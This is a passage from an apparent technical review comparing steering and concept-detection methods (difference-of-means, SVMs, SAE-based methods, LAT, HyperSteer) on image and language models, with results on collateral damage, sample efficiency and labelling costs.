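and a small classifier then uses the edited vector for a task such as identifying a skin lesion. The edit has no strength to tune. Collateral damage is the accuracy that the classifier loses on images without the concept, where a perfect edit would change nothing.

For some images, Zaigrajew and colleagues have an exact copy with a text watermark or a visual corruption added. They measure how much of the harm remains after the edit with

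steering disparity = (A_clean − A_edited) / (A_clean − A_marked),

where A is accuracy on the clean images, on the marked images after the edit, and on the marked images before it. If a watermark lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% and the edit restores it to 84%, the disparity is 6/30 = 0.2. A disparity of 0 means full recovery and 1 means no improvement.

The table shows DINOv2 results for faces, averaged over 39 concepts such as "bald", and SigLIP results for a "husky" watermark on images of cats. The linear SVM is a classifier fitted to leave the widest gap between the two groups. AurA weights each entry of the vector by how well that entry alone detects the concept, and SAE-AurA does the same with SAE features. S&PTopK trains a classifier on 16 SAE features.

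| Method | Faces, AUROC | Faces, collateral damage (points) | Watermark, F1 | Watermark, disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| S&PTopK | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Difference-of-means | 0.83 | 15.3 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| SAE-AurA | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| PCA | 0.68 | 8.26 | 0.46 | 3.6 |
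| LAT | 0.56 | 2.77 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The two linear classifiers detect facial concepts best and match two nonlinear classifiers on the same data. LAT detects the watermark poorly but removes its effect almost completely. A good detection score therefore doesn't guarantee good steering here either, and neither the judge nor text length can be the reason.

Removing baldness with difference-of-means lowers accuracy by 15 points on faces that aren't bald, while using an SVM barely affects accuracy. The classifier's task is to tell men from women, and most bald faces are male, so the likely explanation is that the average difference between bald and other faces also contains a good deal of gender information, which the classifier needs. An SVM can exclude gender from the direction it finds. The watermark images come in pairs that differ only in the watermark, so the average difference is mostly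 watermark, and difference-of-means steers much better than the SVM.

The filtered SAE methods do little damage, and on skin lesions they have the two lowest averages (0.72 and 1.23 points, against 1.55 for the SVM), although the uncertainties are larger than the differences. Low damage doesn't prove that a method has isolated a concept, since removing a direction that the classifier ignores would do no damage either. In SAE-AurA, each facial concept's direction has, on average, a cosine similarity of 1.00 with the most similar direction for another concept, so the method can hardly be removing one specific concept.

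LAT's success also depends on the exact pairs. On images with added noise or blur, LAT lowered SigLIP's accuracy, with disparities of 1.5 to 1.6. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that PCA does best on corrupted images, but in these SigLIP results no method recovers more than 7% of the accuracy lost to noise or 19% of that lost to blur. The benchmark has no prompting baseline, and every SAE method in it uses labelled examples, so it can't test AxBench's two most disputed comparisons.

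### How many labelled examples does each method need?

Difference-of-means and HyperSteer need few, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 need more. Yang and colleagues trained the methods on 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept and compared the results with those from the full 144:

sample efficiency = 100 × (improvement with n examples) / (improvement with 144),

where improvement means the gain in AxBench's overall score over the unsteered model. They tested 50 concepts and kept the steering strength that was best with the full data. On the 9B model, HyperSteer and difference-of-means kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few examples. Most methods approached their full effect as the data grew, though not always steadily. Each size used one random draw of examples, so some of the bumps may be luck.

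A method can have high efficiency but a small effect. With all the data, difference-of-means improves the score by 0.346, which is 29% of A-PSR's improvement of 1.18. With fewer examples, difference-of-means could rank above A-PSR only if A-PSR kept less than 29% of its improvement.

The two efficient methods probably need little data for different reasons. Difference-of-means only averages token activations, without fitting anything, and even six texts contain several hundred of them. HyperSteer starts from a pretrained network and trains on all the concepts together, so six examples for each of 500 concepts add up to 3,000. FLAS also shares its training across concepts but needs more data, perhaps because its network has to learn a whole path from scratch.

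Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with ReFT-r1 on ten concepts, using from 6 to 144 examples and averaging the results over three random seeds. At the earlier layers, scores rose with more data and then levelled off, though the trend was less clear for detection on the larger model. Using more than 144 examples would therefore probably not raise ReFT-r1's scores to the level of prompting.

On images, methods based on averages also need less data than trained classifiers. Zaigrajew and colleagues find that the averages settle at about 300 examples per group on faces and at 50 to 100 on watermarks. The classifiers keep improving on faces up to 500 examples, and possibly beyond. AxBench has 72 examples per group, and difference-of-means and the linear probe tie there at detecting concepts. With more data, the probe might do better than difference-of-means, although both are already close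 to the maximum score.

Tuning can matter more than the number of examples. To save computation, Wu and colleagues chose training settings for their direction-based methods by testing how well the methods detected ten concepts, then used the same settings for steering. This may have hurt the supervised steering vector, since a similar vector performed far better in the RePS study after more thorough tuning. No method in the sample-size tests is known to have improved nearly as much with extra examples.

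### What does a concept cost?

The labelled examples for one concept cost Wu and colleagues about $0.008. At this rate, 500 concepts would cost $4 and 16,000 would cost $128. For their set of about 16,000 concepts, they used 72 shorter examples per concept, which should have cost less than half of the $128.

Training an SAE is a large one-time cost, after which each further concept costs only its label. Wu and colleagues describe the supervised methods as much cheaper but give no price for training an SAE. If one cost $10,000, labelled examples would be cheaper for anyone who wanted fewer than 1.25 million concepts, which is more than the largest Gemma Scope dictionary contains. Public SAEs for Gemma 2 are free, but someone with a newer model may have to train one. Supervised directions can also be added without retraining the existing ones.

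Good feature labels can cost more than labelled examples. The labelling agent DAFI uses 758,000 tokens per feature. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and at those prices labelling one feature would cost $0.11 to $0.45, or 14 to 57 times as much as 144 labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen use forum tags instead of a language model, but their full experiment takes up to 24 hours on a node with H100 GPUs for most forums and keeps only the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

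The $0.008 doesn't include the cost of choosing the steering strength, which prompting avoids. AxBench uses 70 responses for this, and each needs three ratings. If a rating takes 400 tokens of input and 80 of explanation, the 210 ratings cost about $0.02, more than twice as much as the training data.
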